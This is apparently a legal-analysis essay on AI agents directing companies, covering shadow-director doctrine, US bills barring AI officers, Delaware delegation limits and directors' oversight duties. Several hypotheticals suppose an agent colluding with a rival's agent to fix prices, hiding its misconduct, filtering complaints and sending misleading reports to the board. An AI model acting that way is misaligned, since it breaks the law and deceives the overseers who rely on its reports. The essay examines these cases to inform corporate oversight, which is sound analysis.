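British law has two doctrines for people who direct a company without holding the office of director. A *de facto* director acts as a director without a valid appointment. The statutory basis is section 250 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which defines "director" to include any person occupying that position, whatever their title. Section 251 defines a *shadow director* as a person whose "directions or instructions" the board is accustomed to follow. Shadow directors owe a director's general duties as far as those duties can apply to them. Several Commonwealth countries use much the same definitions.

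Suppose a small company's only director, Hale, has approved everything an AI agent has sent him for two years. The agent can be neither a de facto nor a shadow director, because both sections require a "person", even though it is directing the company in the everyday sense and Hale is certainly accustomed to following it. A court ruling otherwise would change little, because neither damages nor disqualification would be effective against the agent.

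A claimant would have a stronger case against the agent's operator. Suppose that Okoro, who owns most of the shares, set up the agent, gave it detailed instructions about suppliers and prices, and told Hale to do whatever the agent proposed. The directions are then hers in substance, though software delivered them. *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* would help the claimant, because the Court of Appeal held that a shadow director must have real influence over the company's affairs, but need not control all of them or work in secret.

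The case is much weaker if Okoro only told the agent to maximise profit. If the agent then breaks a contract with a supplier, Okoro has not directed Hale to break it and may not know that the supplier exists. A claimant could argue that Okoro adopted the agent's instructions as her own when she told Hale to obey it. Okoro could answer that wanting a profit does not make a shareholder a director. The wording of section 251 supports either reading. Okoro's answer gets stronger as the agent gets more freedom, which is awkward because the doctrine is meant to identify whoever is really in charge.

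A supplier that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is even less likely to be a shadow director. It gives no directions to any particular board, and usually does not know what its product has recommended. Section 251 also exempts advice given in a professional capacity. Whether a software company's product gives such advice is debatable, but the supplier would certainly argue that it does. A supplier that set the agent's targets for one company, watched its results and overrode its choices would be much more likely to count as a shadow director, because it would be doing roughly what Okoro did in the first version of the story.

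For the purposes of a director's general duties, a parent company is not a shadow director of its subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors are accustomed to following its instructions. A parent could therefore run one agent for thirty subsidiaries and have each local board follow the agent's instructions, and this alone would not make the parent owe those subsidiaries a director's duties.

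Proof may at least be easier with an AI agent than with a person. A claimant has to show a habit of obedience, and people who give orders informally rarely leave a full record of them. An agent's logs could record each recommendation, when the director opened it and how soon approval followed. If Hale approved all four hundred recommendations, most of them within a minute, that would be strong evidence that Hale was not deciding anything.

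### Bills to bar AI agents from office

Some American legislators want to close the gap in the law on roles below the board by statute. The clearest proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from being appointed or serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and make any such appointment void (§ 1357.04). Other sections would bar AI systems from owning property and make the owner or user responsible for the harm an AI system causes. "Owner" covers anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, so it might include a supplier who would not count as a shadow director.

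Representative Claggett introduced House Bill 469 on 23 September 2025, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a report by the legislature's research staff. The bill was still in the House Technology and Innovation Committee in April 2026, according to its official status page, *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives). In November, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to adopt AI rules before the legislature's December deadline. A bill that has not passed when the two-year session ends lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

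The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* contained nearly the same ban, and a committee merged it with a companion bill, HB 1746. The merged text, the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, kept the ban on AI officers, directors and managers. It also would have shielded developers and deployers that followed a recognised standard for managing AI risk from punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence. The committee approved it by 10 votes to 0, as the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records, but it died when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a tracker of AI laws. Ungovr blames pressure from the Trump administration for states to defer to federal regulation, and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband.

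The Kentucky proposal has a different purpose. In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced that she would introduce a bill under which AI could not count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) also describes the bill as being about people who use AI to commit crimes. Neither account mentions holding office in a company.

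No state appears to have enacted a ban like Ohio's. Several have passed laws on whether AI can be a person, and these affect company office only indirectly:

- **Idaho** provided in 2022 that AI, along with animals and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood".
- **Utah** followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. A company's board is not a governmental entity, so the law does not stop a board from giving an agent a title. It does stop a court from treating the agent as a person afterwards.
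- **Tennessee** enacted a law in April 2026 under which "person", wherever its code uses the word, does not include AI, an algorithm, software or any type of machine, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* reports.

North Dakota is not on this list because, as Liebman shows, its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023 and left only a general definition of "person". Some surveys, such as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), still include the state. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill had not become law when LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) recorded its last action in April.

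Tennessee's law comes closest to addressing the gap in Delaware and California, because it would defeat the argument that "person" might include software. Its sponsors had company office in mind. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they cited the appointment of a robot chief executive at "a major international company". If they meant NetDragon's Tang Yu, the example is poor, because the humans at NetDragon kept their jobs and authority. Nevada still has the strictest rule for officers among these American states, though that rule does not mention AI.

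The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or provides for review as the science of machine consciousness develops. The objection is reasonable for a law that declares what AI can never be, but weaker for a ban on AI officers. A legislature could justify that ban by arguing that shareholders need someone to sue, whether or not software is conscious.

It is unclear whom Ohio's § 1357.04 covers. "Manager" might mean only someone who holds the formal position of manager in an LLC, or it might mean anyone who manages. On the wider reading, Luna could not lawfully run a shop in Ohio. A program that draws up a warehouse's shifts might also be an unlawful manager, because the bill defines AI broadly enough to include software that follows fixed rules. On the narrow reading, the ban would depend on formal titles, so it would apply to an agent that is a manager in name only but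 not to one that manages without a title. Many companies based in Ohio have Delaware charters, and they would argue that Delaware law decides who their officers are.

Another section of the bill, § 1357.07, would probably have more effect. It would require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system whose outputs could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and failure to supervise the system could count as negligence. The duty would apply whatever the company calls the agent, so it would cover Hale's company as much as one that gave its AI the title of chief executive.

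## How much of its authority a board may hand to an AI agent

Hale, the director who approved everything an AI agent sent him, held his seat lawfully. The rules on delegation determine whether he could lawfully leave so much of his work to the agent. They allow a great deal of delegation, because the board of a large company could not price every tin of paint or interview every driver.

### Directing without managing

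Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate management. The directors of a grocery chain, for example, can meet six times a year and let officers run the shops in between, as long as they keep directing those officers. A board abdicates if it hands over so much authority that it no longer directs whoever manages the company.

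Chief Justice Veasey (1996), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Grimes v. Donald*, restated two older descriptions of that limit. Directors may not delegate duties that lie "at the heart of the management of the corporation", and courts will not enforce agreements that remove "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. Both phrases are too general to decide much by themselves, so the facts of the cases matter more than usual.

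In 1990, DSC Communications, a Texas maker of telecommunications equipment, signed employment agreements that made its chief executive, James Donald, responsible for "the general management of the affairs of the company", though he still reported to the board. If Donald judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could give notice, and if the board did not correct the problem, he could leave and be paid as if he had been dismissed without cause. His salary of more than $650,000 and his bonuses would continue for up to six and a half years, and with lifetime medical benefits and other payments, the package could total about $20 million. A shareholder named Grimes asked the board to cancel the agreements and sued when it refused, arguing that the potential payout would deter directors from overruling Donald.

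The court first found that the agreements did not formally prevent the board from using its powers. In the older cases that Grimes relied on, directors had bound themselves, for instance by promising to vote as an arbitrator decided if they could not agree, but DSC's directors had made no such promise. The court then considered whether the agreements had the same effect in practice. The trial judge had assumed that a contract could amount to abdication if it stopped a board from doing its job, and Veasey assessed the claim on that assumption. The court found that $20 million was not enough to do this to the board of a company of DSC's size, and that the fear that it might one day be enough was speculation. It upheld the dismissal, finding "only a rather unusual contract, but not a case of abdication".

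Veasey added that every business decision limits the board's later choices. A board that chooses to make bricks, for example, is less free to make bottles. By the same reasoning, a retailer's board that builds its ordering system around an AI agent does not abdicate its authority merely because changing course would be expensive.

*Grimes* also makes abdication easier to challenge than careless management. A shareholder can bring the claim directly, without the obstacles of a derivative suit, and the business judgment rule does not protect the board's opinion that its arrangement is lawful. But a shareholder who wins receives no money. The court declares the arrangement invalid and leaves the board to manage the company again.

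### The Moelis agreement

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, paying most dividends, and appointing or removing senior officers. He could also name a majority of the directors. When a court ruled on a pension fund's challenge to the agreement, he owned about 6.5% of the equity and held 40.4% of the votes.

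In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist trial court for company disputes, ruled for the fund on most points. He drew a two-step test from decades of decisions. A court first decides whether a contract term concerns the company's internal governance or belongs to an ordinary commercial bargain. For example, a lender may restrict dividends to protect its loan. If the term concerns governance, the court then decides whether it substantially removes the directors' own judgment. The Moelis agreement had no evident commercial bargain behind it, and the board could not end it. Laster struck down the eighteen consent rights as a group, though he observed that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter.

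The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *Senate Bill 313* (2024). The bill added § 122(18), which lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders that it will take certain actions, refrain from them or first seek someone's consent, without putting the promise in its charter. Winston & Strawn's *Delaware Passes Controversial Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* summarises critics' objection that this undercuts § 141(a) by approving the transfer of governance rights with no meaningful restrictions.

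The same bill's change to § 122(5) matters more for AI agents. Any appointment or delegation that empowers "an officer or agent" to act for the company remains subject to § 141(a), and the bill's official synopsis lists *Grimes* among the cases that still apply. The new freedom is for contracts with shareholders, and an AI agent cannot own shares. But a founder who owns shares might try to use § 122(18) to have the company promise never to override the founder's chosen agent. That promise would bind only the company. Its directors would keep their fiduciary duties, including when deciding whether the company should break the promise and pay damages.

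On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the fund had sued too late. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the case turned on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act is one the company could never lawfully do, and it can be challenged at any time. A voidable act is one the company could have done properly but did not, and a court may refuse to hear a challenge that comes unreasonably late. The company could have given Moelis his rights through its charter, so the agreement was at worst voidable, and nine years was too long to wait to challenge it. The court never decided whether the agreement violated § 141(a), so it did not reject Laster's test. No judgment now rests on that test, but it remains the most thorough account of how the cases fit together.

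The reasoning on appeal could produce a different result for an AI agent. Since even a charter cannot transfer the board's powers directly to software, a shareholder could argue that handing them all to an agent is void and open to challenge at any time. The company would reply that its charter could have named another company that runs the agent. Delaware courts are still working out the scope of the distinction between void and voidable acts. *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) describes a June decision of more than 100 pages on the subject, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*.

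It could also be hard to tell when the time limit for a legal challenge starts. DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains that the time for challenging an agreement runs from its signing, while the time for challenging a particular act under it runs from that act. An agent may acquire its authority through many small changes to its permissions, without anyone signing an agreement. Shareholders would probably find it easier to challenge one of the agent's decisions than to identify the day the board gave up control.

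### Three grants of authority

Suppose that Harrow, a Delaware company with 200 hardware shops, is considering how much to hand to an AI agent.

Under the most cautious plan, the agent sets prices within 10% of a list that the head of sales draws up. It can charge between $36 and $44 for a drill listed at $40, and any regional manager can freeze the prices. This delegation is almost certainly valid because the task is narrow, Harrow can take it back in minutes, and the directors can understand what the agent does without technical knowledge.

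Harrow's plan is safe mainly because no law reserves the pricing of drills to a board, so the 10% limit matters less than it seems to. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), which Laster reviews, directors agreed to issue shares in exchange for another company's shares and let an appraiser fix the ratio within set bounds. The court held the arrangement invalid despite the bounds, because the law gave that valuation to the directors. The legislature has since relaxed the rule for share issues and mergers, so that a merger price can depend on facts outside the agreement, including a determination someone makes later. Whether an AI agent's valuation would count as such a fact is an open question.

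A broader plan lets the agent make all operating decisions: suppliers, stock, staffing, opening hours and advertising. The board approves an annual budget, keeps control of strategy, mergers and dividends, reviews results every month and can withdraw the agent's authority on a day's notice. The agent's authority is about as broad as Donald's was at DSC, but without the $20 million penalty if the board interferes. This plan is probably also valid.

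In two cases from Laster's survey, the outcome depended heavily on whether the board could end the contract at short notice. In *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), a board hired a firm to manage the company's investments and could cancel the contract at any time. The court rejected the claim of improper delegation. In the *Bally's Grand* case (1997), a management company had "uninterrupted control" of a casino that was its client's only asset. The client's board could not unreasonably refuse the budget, and could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that its fiduciary duties required it. The court allowed the improper delegation claim to proceed.

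The monthly review is the weak part of Harrow's plan, because the directors would review decisions that the agent had already carried out. Moelis's consent rights, by contrast, allowed review of proposals before the board could act on them. Laster, explaining why those rights amounted to control, quoted the remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". If Harrow's agent takes 2,000 decisions a day, each meeting covers about 60,000. No court would expect the directors to check them one by one, since the staff of 200 shops also make thousands of decisions a day. A court could reasonably expect figures that come from somewhere other than the agent, an employee who can question its choices, and a way for serious losses to reach the board before the next meeting. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, excused a worker's lateness for weeks, and a monthly report written by Luna might never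 have mentioned it.

Directors who merely received and filed such reports would be in a worse position. In *Rich v. Chong* (2013), the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against directors who had kept their formal authority but failed to investigate a shareholder's complaint properly and let management decide matters without oversight.

Who sets the agent's goals also matters. Kahl, writing about automated decision systems in companies, argues that directors may delegate operations but must keep responsibility for the criteria by which the company frames, ranks and supervises its actions. This goes a little further than the wording of *Grimes*, though the trial judge in that case similarly listed setting goals, approving strategies and monitoring progress as the board's own work. On Kahl's view, Harrow's agent may choose a ladder supplier, but the directors should decide how much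 extra cost to accept for a safer ladder.

The most extreme plan lets the agent decide everything, including strategy and budget, with no practical way for the board to override it. If a contract forbids the board from intervening, the arrangement fails at the first stage of *Grimes*. In a more likely version, the contract lets Harrow cancel at any time, but the board cannot use that legal power in practice because the company has dismissed its buyers, nobody on the staff knows the suppliers, and the shelves would be empty within two weeks of switching the agent off.

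A court would then have to judge the practical effect, and the size of the cost would matter. At DSC, $20 million was too little to amount to abdication. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), the court allowed the claim to proceed where a chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if two directors, one-third of the board, were replaced. If switching off the agent would cost Harrow a week's sales, its position is closer to DSC's. If it would bankrupt the company, the arrangement is probably abdication. The cases don't support a firmer conclusion because they concern contracts, resolutions and bylaws, whereas Harrow's directors would have lost control through dependence on a machine.

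That dependence is likely to grow slowly. Veasey noted the trial judge's remark that a case would be even harder if a contract came to paralyse the board in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen when signing it. Harrow might start with a full purchasing department and lose it over three years of sensible cost cuts. The remedy is weakest for the company that most needs it, because declaring the grant invalid would not bring those buyers back.

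These tests measure how much authority the board has kept, not whether the agent is doing what the board wants. Harrow's directors could set careful goals, retain an off switch and fully satisfy *Grimes* while a misaligned agent pursued something else and reported satisfactory figures. In that situation, the rule against abdication helps only by preserving the board's ability to act once somebody notices.

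### The comparison with a chief executive

Boards already defer to human chief executives, often for years, and approve most of what they propose. If Donald could have general management of DSC, it seems inconsistent to object to an agent having general management of Harrow. The agent is even easier to dismiss, because it has no severance terms and will not sue.

A board that defers to its chief executive still keeps its authority. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) describes a case at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. The board suspended and then dismissed a long-serving chief executive despite strong financial results, and in April 2026 the Court of Chancery held that it had acted within its authority and in good faith. An AI agent with an equally good record would have no better claim to stay, but the board would need someone able to take over its work.

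The usual reply to comparing an AI agent with a chief executive is that a chief executive also owes fiduciary duties, so the company can sue the chief executive as well as the directors. Putting an AI agent in the same role doesn't give the company anyone besides the directors to sue.

This reply is correct about accountability, but it does not prove abdication. The decision in *Grimes* depended on what the board had retained, and its test does not depend on whether the delegate owes duties. An agent's lack of duties matters more for how closely the board should supervise it. A board can reasonably relax a little when the person running the business could lose a career over a serious lie, but it has no such reason with software. The same light supervision might therefore be acceptable for a chief executive and careless for an agent, even though both delegations are valid.

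### Other countries

In British law, section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires each director to exercise independent judgment. A director may take advice and may delegate, but may not treat someone else's view as binding. Hale uses his own judgment if he reads and considers the agent's proposal before agreeing to it, but not if he approves it unread within a minute. The section makes an exception for an agreement, properly entered into by the company, that restricts its directors' future discretion. A company might try to use this exception by signing a contract with a software supplier that commits it to follow the supplier's agent, but the directors would still owe their other duties when they signed the contract and afterwards.

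The leading British case on supervision is *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), which arose from the collapse of Barings Bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million while controlling both the trading and the office that recorded it. His superiors believed he was earning large profits at very little risk. When the government sought to disqualify three former directors, the judge held that directors must keep enough knowledge and understanding of the business to do their job. They may delegate and may trust their subordinates to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise them. The amount of supervision required depends on the facts, including the director's role. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2000.

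*Barings* may demand more than *Grimes* of a board that uses AI. Besides having the power to intervene, directors must understand the business well enough to know when to use it. The warning sign at Barings was unexplained success. Directors who cannot explain an agent's excellent monthly profits are in much the same position, even if their contract lets them switch it off.

Under section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act 2001, directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. Section 190 makes each director responsible for what the delegate does, as if the directors had done it themselves. A director is not responsible if they believed on reasonable grounds "at all times" that the delegate would respect the duties that the Act and the constitution impose on directors, and also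 believed on reasonable grounds, after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable and competent. The "at all times" requirement would be hard to meet for an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

German law bars a company's managing board from delegating its core management tasks. Section 76(1) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the board to manage the company on its own responsibility. Legal commentators generally count business planning, coordination, control and filling senior posts among the core tasks. An AI agent may prepare and carry out such decisions, but the board members must make them. A Delaware company's charter can move the board's powers elsewhere, but a German company's articles can depart from the Act only where the Act expressly permits it.

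Harrow's three plans would probably fare as follows if it were incorporated in each country:

| Authority given to the agent | Delaware | United Kingdom | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices within limits | Valid | Lawful with ordinary supervision | Lawful | Lawful |
| Operating decisions, reviewed monthly | Valid if the board can really take them back | Lawful if the directors understand and supervise the work | Lawful, but the directors' choice and supervision of the agent are open to question | Lawful only outside the core |
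| Everything, with no practical override | Abdication | Breach of duty by each director | Breach of duty by each director | Unlawful |

### Whether software can be a delegate

Most of these rules are worded as if the delegate is a person. Section 198D ends its list with "any other person". The model articles that many British private companies adopt let directors delegate to "such person or committee" as they think fit. Delaware's § 122(5) refers to "officers and agents". In law an agent is a person who acts for another, so the section does not cover software merely because engineers call it an agent.

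On a literal reading, then, a board that puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing has used a tool and delegated nothing. The board could still face a charge of abdication in Delaware, where the test is what the directors have given up, regardless of who or what received it. Dice are not a delegate either, but a board that made every decision by rolling them would hardly be managing the company.

In Australia, if the law is read literally and the agent is not a person, section 190 does not make the directors responsible for its acts as it would for a delegate's, but it does not give them the defence of reasonable trust either. A court would presumably examine how carefully they chose, tested and supervised the tool. The result may be much the same in most cases, although directors would lose a defence whose terms they could read in advance.

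The simplest way around the wording is to delegate to a person instead of the agent. Harrow's board could give the purchasing power to a head of operations who uses the agent, or to a separate company that runs it. Both are persons in law, so the delegation fits the statutes, and a human head of operations also gives the board someone to question and, if necessary, to sue. The arrangement works only if that person pays attention. If the head of operations approves four hundred recommendations unread, Harrow has Hale's problem one level below the board, and the directors still have to notice it.

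## What human directors owe when an AI agent makes the decisions

Harrow's directors may have acted lawfully in letting an AI agent run the company's 200 hardware shops, but still have done their own jobs badly. Suppose the agent misreads a warm September, orders 40,000 patio heaters and loses Harrow $6 million. No director chose the heaters or knew about the order before the monthly review. A shareholder who wants the directors to repay the loss must therefore identify something the directors themselves did wrong.

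Predictions about a suit against directors over an AI agent's decisions rely on analogy. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera (2026) reasons from cases about human employees to explain how Delaware's rules on supervision apply to AI, but cites no ruling on a board decision made by AI.

### Careless decisions

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen distinguished two kinds of claim against careless directors. The first concerns a loss from a decision the board made, and the second concerns a loss from something the board never considered.

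Approving the agent is a board decision, so the business judgment rule applies and a court looks at how the directors made that decision. In Allen's view, directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" if their process was rational or they used it in a good-faith effort to serve the company. If Harrow's directors had someone test the agent on last year's stock, asked how it handled seasonal goods and took advice from somebody other than the seller, a court would not ask whether they chose the right agent. If they approved it at the end of a sales demonstration without asking how often it went wrong, the shareholder could argue that they were grossly negligent.

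The business judgment rule does not strictly cover the heater order, because the board never considered it and so made no judgment to which a court could defer. But Allen observed that most of a company's decisions never reach the board, and directors are not liable merely because one of them turns out badly. The shareholder would have to prove a failure of supervision, which is harder than proving a careless decision.

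Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that AI weakens the case for the business judgment rule. Courts defer to directors, they say, on the assumption that directors make their own decisions and know the business better than a judge does. If directors adopt the output of a system that they cannot question, the rule may protect abdication instead of judgment. This is a good argument against deferring to a board that approves a merger because a model recommended it. It is weaker in the case of the heaters, because if a human buyer had ordered them, the directors would have known just as little, and nobody would have treated the order as their judgment.

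Even a shareholder who proves gross negligence will often recover nothing from the directors. Under § 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages to the company and its shareholders. The exemption can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends or share purchases, or improper personal benefits, so it mainly protects directors who were careless. It applies only to damages, so a court could still order the board to change how the company uses the AI agent.

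Officers get less protection than directors. A charter may exempt certain senior officers when shareholders sue on their own behalf, but not when the company sues or a shareholder brings a derivative suit. If Harrow's head of operations is an officer and approved the heater order unread, the company could recover from her for gross negligence while the directors who chose the agent paid nothing. The person most at risk of liability may therefore be someone who had no say in buying the agent, so she has good reason to ask about insurance before taking the job. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, a commentary on directors' personal risk, recommends that companies update their indemnity terms for directors to account for AI claims.

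### Relying on what an AI produces

Directors may also defend themselves by showing that they relied on somebody competent. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on any other person whom the company selected "with reasonable care", if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expert competence.

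Suppose Harrow's agent recommends buying a smaller chain for $80 million, and the directors agree and overpay. The agent is not an officer, an employee or an "other person". An article on the legal news site Mondaq concludes that a board can therefore rely on an AI's advice only through the humans who use and validate the AI.

Company records may be an exception, because § 141(e) does not require a person to have made them. If the agent keeps Harrow's inventory ledger, a director who trusts its count of ladders is probably relying on the company's records. But a recommendation to spend $80 million should not become a record merely because the agent saved it in the company's files, since § 141(e)'s list of the officers, employees and experts directors may rely on would then serve little purpose.

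California's list of sources directors may rely on, in *Corporations Code section 309*, covers officers and employees, lawyers, accountants and other experts, and board committees. It does not mention company records in general. A commentary on JD Supra suggests that AI could qualify as an expert "person" because the state defines that word loosely. Like the argument for a "President AI", this one is weak because no statute has made software a person.

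Relying on a human who vouches for the agent's output is more promising. Harrow's finance chief is an officer, so the wording of § 141(e) covers her report if she presents the agent's valuation. But directors who know that she only forwarded it can hardly claim to have relied in good faith on her opinion. She would need to have checked the valuation in some way, perhaps by rebuilding it from the smaller chain's accounts or comparing it with the prices of similar chains.

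California law makes this clearer. The director must believe that the officer is "reliable and competent in the matters presented" and must inquire further when circumstances call for it. A finance chief who cannot explain why the agent arrived at $80 million is probably not competent in that matter, even if she does the rest of her job well.

The finance chief cannot use § 141(e) to defend her own reliance on the agent, because the section protects only directors. It also does not help the directors defend the heater order, because nobody gave them any information about the order before the agent placed it. They can cite only what they learned when they approved the agent and the reports they have received since.

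Strictly, the duty to select an expert "with reasonable care" would apply to choosing the firm that supplies the agent, not to choosing the agent, but it is still a useful guide to what a careful board would do. Before hiring a human valuer, a board would look at qualifications, past work and conflicts of interest. For an agent, past work is the most informative, provided that it resembles the work the company has in mind. The results Srinivasan and colleagues obtained on one task did not carry over to another, so a good general score would give Harrow little evidence of how the agent buys heaters.

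A board must also keep reviewing its choice of agent, because the supplier may replace the underlying model. Matera's companion post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that § 141(e) may give little protection to a board that delegates oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders whether to trust it.

### The oversight duty

Since charters remove most liability for carelessness, shareholders often try to prove that directors supervised the company in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963) that directors without cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. *Caremark* narrowed that decision. Prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, of paying doctors for referring patients. The company pleaded guilty to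 mail fraud and paid out roughly $250 million, and its shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the wrongdoing.

Allen held that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system that gives directors timely and accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment. He thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted of modest changes to the company's procedures.

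The present test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The investigation began with two men who ran a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a Tennessee branch. Under the test, directors breach the oversight duty in either of two ways:

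- **No system:** they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- **Ignored warnings:** they set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of problems needing their attention.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The court classed the breach as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not cover it.

AmSouth's directors won their case even though a federal agency had found that the bank's programme against money laundering lacked adequate board oversight. The bank had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a committee on suspicious activity. Although this system failed badly, its existence showed that the directors had tried to oversee compliance.

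These claims usually fail, mainly because of the knowledge requirement. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in company law for a plaintiff. To take the claim out of the board's hands, shareholders must also plead detailed facts before the suit gives them access to the other side's evidence. The plaintiffs in *Stone* relied on a consultant's report, but it described AmSouth's controls at length, and the court used it to dismiss their case.

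Plaintiffs have done better when a board had no system for monitoring the risk that mattered most to the business. In 2015, a listeria outbreak forced the ice cream maker Blue Bell to recall all its products and lay off over a third of its workforce. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* reports that the outbreak was linked to three deaths. According to JD Supra, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received test results showing listeria in some plants, but *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* notes that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of those results.

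The shareholder found much of this by demanding to inspect the company's records before suing. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed his claim to proceed. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal food-safety rules did not help the directors, because it did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety. The court decided only that the shareholder had adequately alleged a breach, although Montagnani and Passador describe it as finding one.

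In 2021 the Court of Chancery took a similar approach to Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. CLS Blue Sky Blog attributes the inference of bad faith in that case to failures to escalate serious risks, not to the complexity of the information. In *McDonald's*, in 2023, the same court extended the oversight duty to officers, who owe it within the areas they run. That case concerned a head of human resources accused of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. Matera notes that the extension remains debated, and thinks it is especially significant for AI because officers in charge of technology and compliance often work closer to the systems than the board does. At Harrow, the duty would fall on the head of operations as well as the directors.

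### When the agent breaks the law

Harrow's agent could do something worse than buy too many heaters. Suppose it emails a rival chain's agent and the two agree not to sell a popular drill for less than $40, much as three models did in Andon Labs' simulation. The authorities fine Harrow $30 million, and a shareholder sues the directors for that amount.

In one version of the story, the board never arranged for anyone to check the agent's messages or report on whether it obeyed competition law. The directors relied only on the supplier's promise of built-in safeguards. The shareholder would argue that these safeguards, like Blue Bell's compliance with federal rules, existed below the board's level. The directors would answer that Harrow had lawyers, auditors and a complaints hotline, and that under *Caremark* they could decide the details of oversight themselves.

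The directors would probably win. They had a general compliance system, so they did not utterly fail to set one up, and drill prices are not a critical risk for a hardware chain in the way that listeria is for an ice-cream maker. The shareholder's best reply is that the agent itself is the critical risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that AI can become critical to a company that builds it into its core operations, and an agent that sets every price and places every order would seem to qualify.

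The outcome of Harrow's case is harder to predict if the board gets all its information about the agent from the agent itself. *Caremark* allows directors to assume that employees are honest unless there are grounds to suspect deception. That assumption is harder to justify for software, which has no career to lose by lying. But the shareholder must still prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and many directors would sincerely regard a detailed weekly report from the agent as supervision.

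In another version, Harrow's lawyer finds the emails in March and tells the board. The directors note the matter but do nothing because margins are up, and the price agreement continues until September. Because they consciously disregarded a warning of illegal conduct, they could be liable for the losses from March onwards, and the charter could not excuse them.

Most warnings would be vaguer than a set of emails. Matera suggests that directors watch for signs that the monitoring itself has gone wrong, such as a model performing worse, the number of alerts holding steady for no known reason, or the system's output conflicting with what regulators or whistleblowers report. If Harrow's agent screens customer complaints, and complaints about prices halve just as a regulator starts asking about them, the board should find out what the agent has been screening out.

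Directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, as Matera observes. The better an agent hides its misconduct, therefore, the less likely the directors are to be liable, as long as they have made some real effort to supervise it. An agent's logs might help a shareholder by showing which reports the directors opened. But 2025 amendments to Delaware's inspection statute generally limit shareholders to formal board materials and similar documents, which may well exclude the logs.

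### Is general evidence of misbehaviour a warning?

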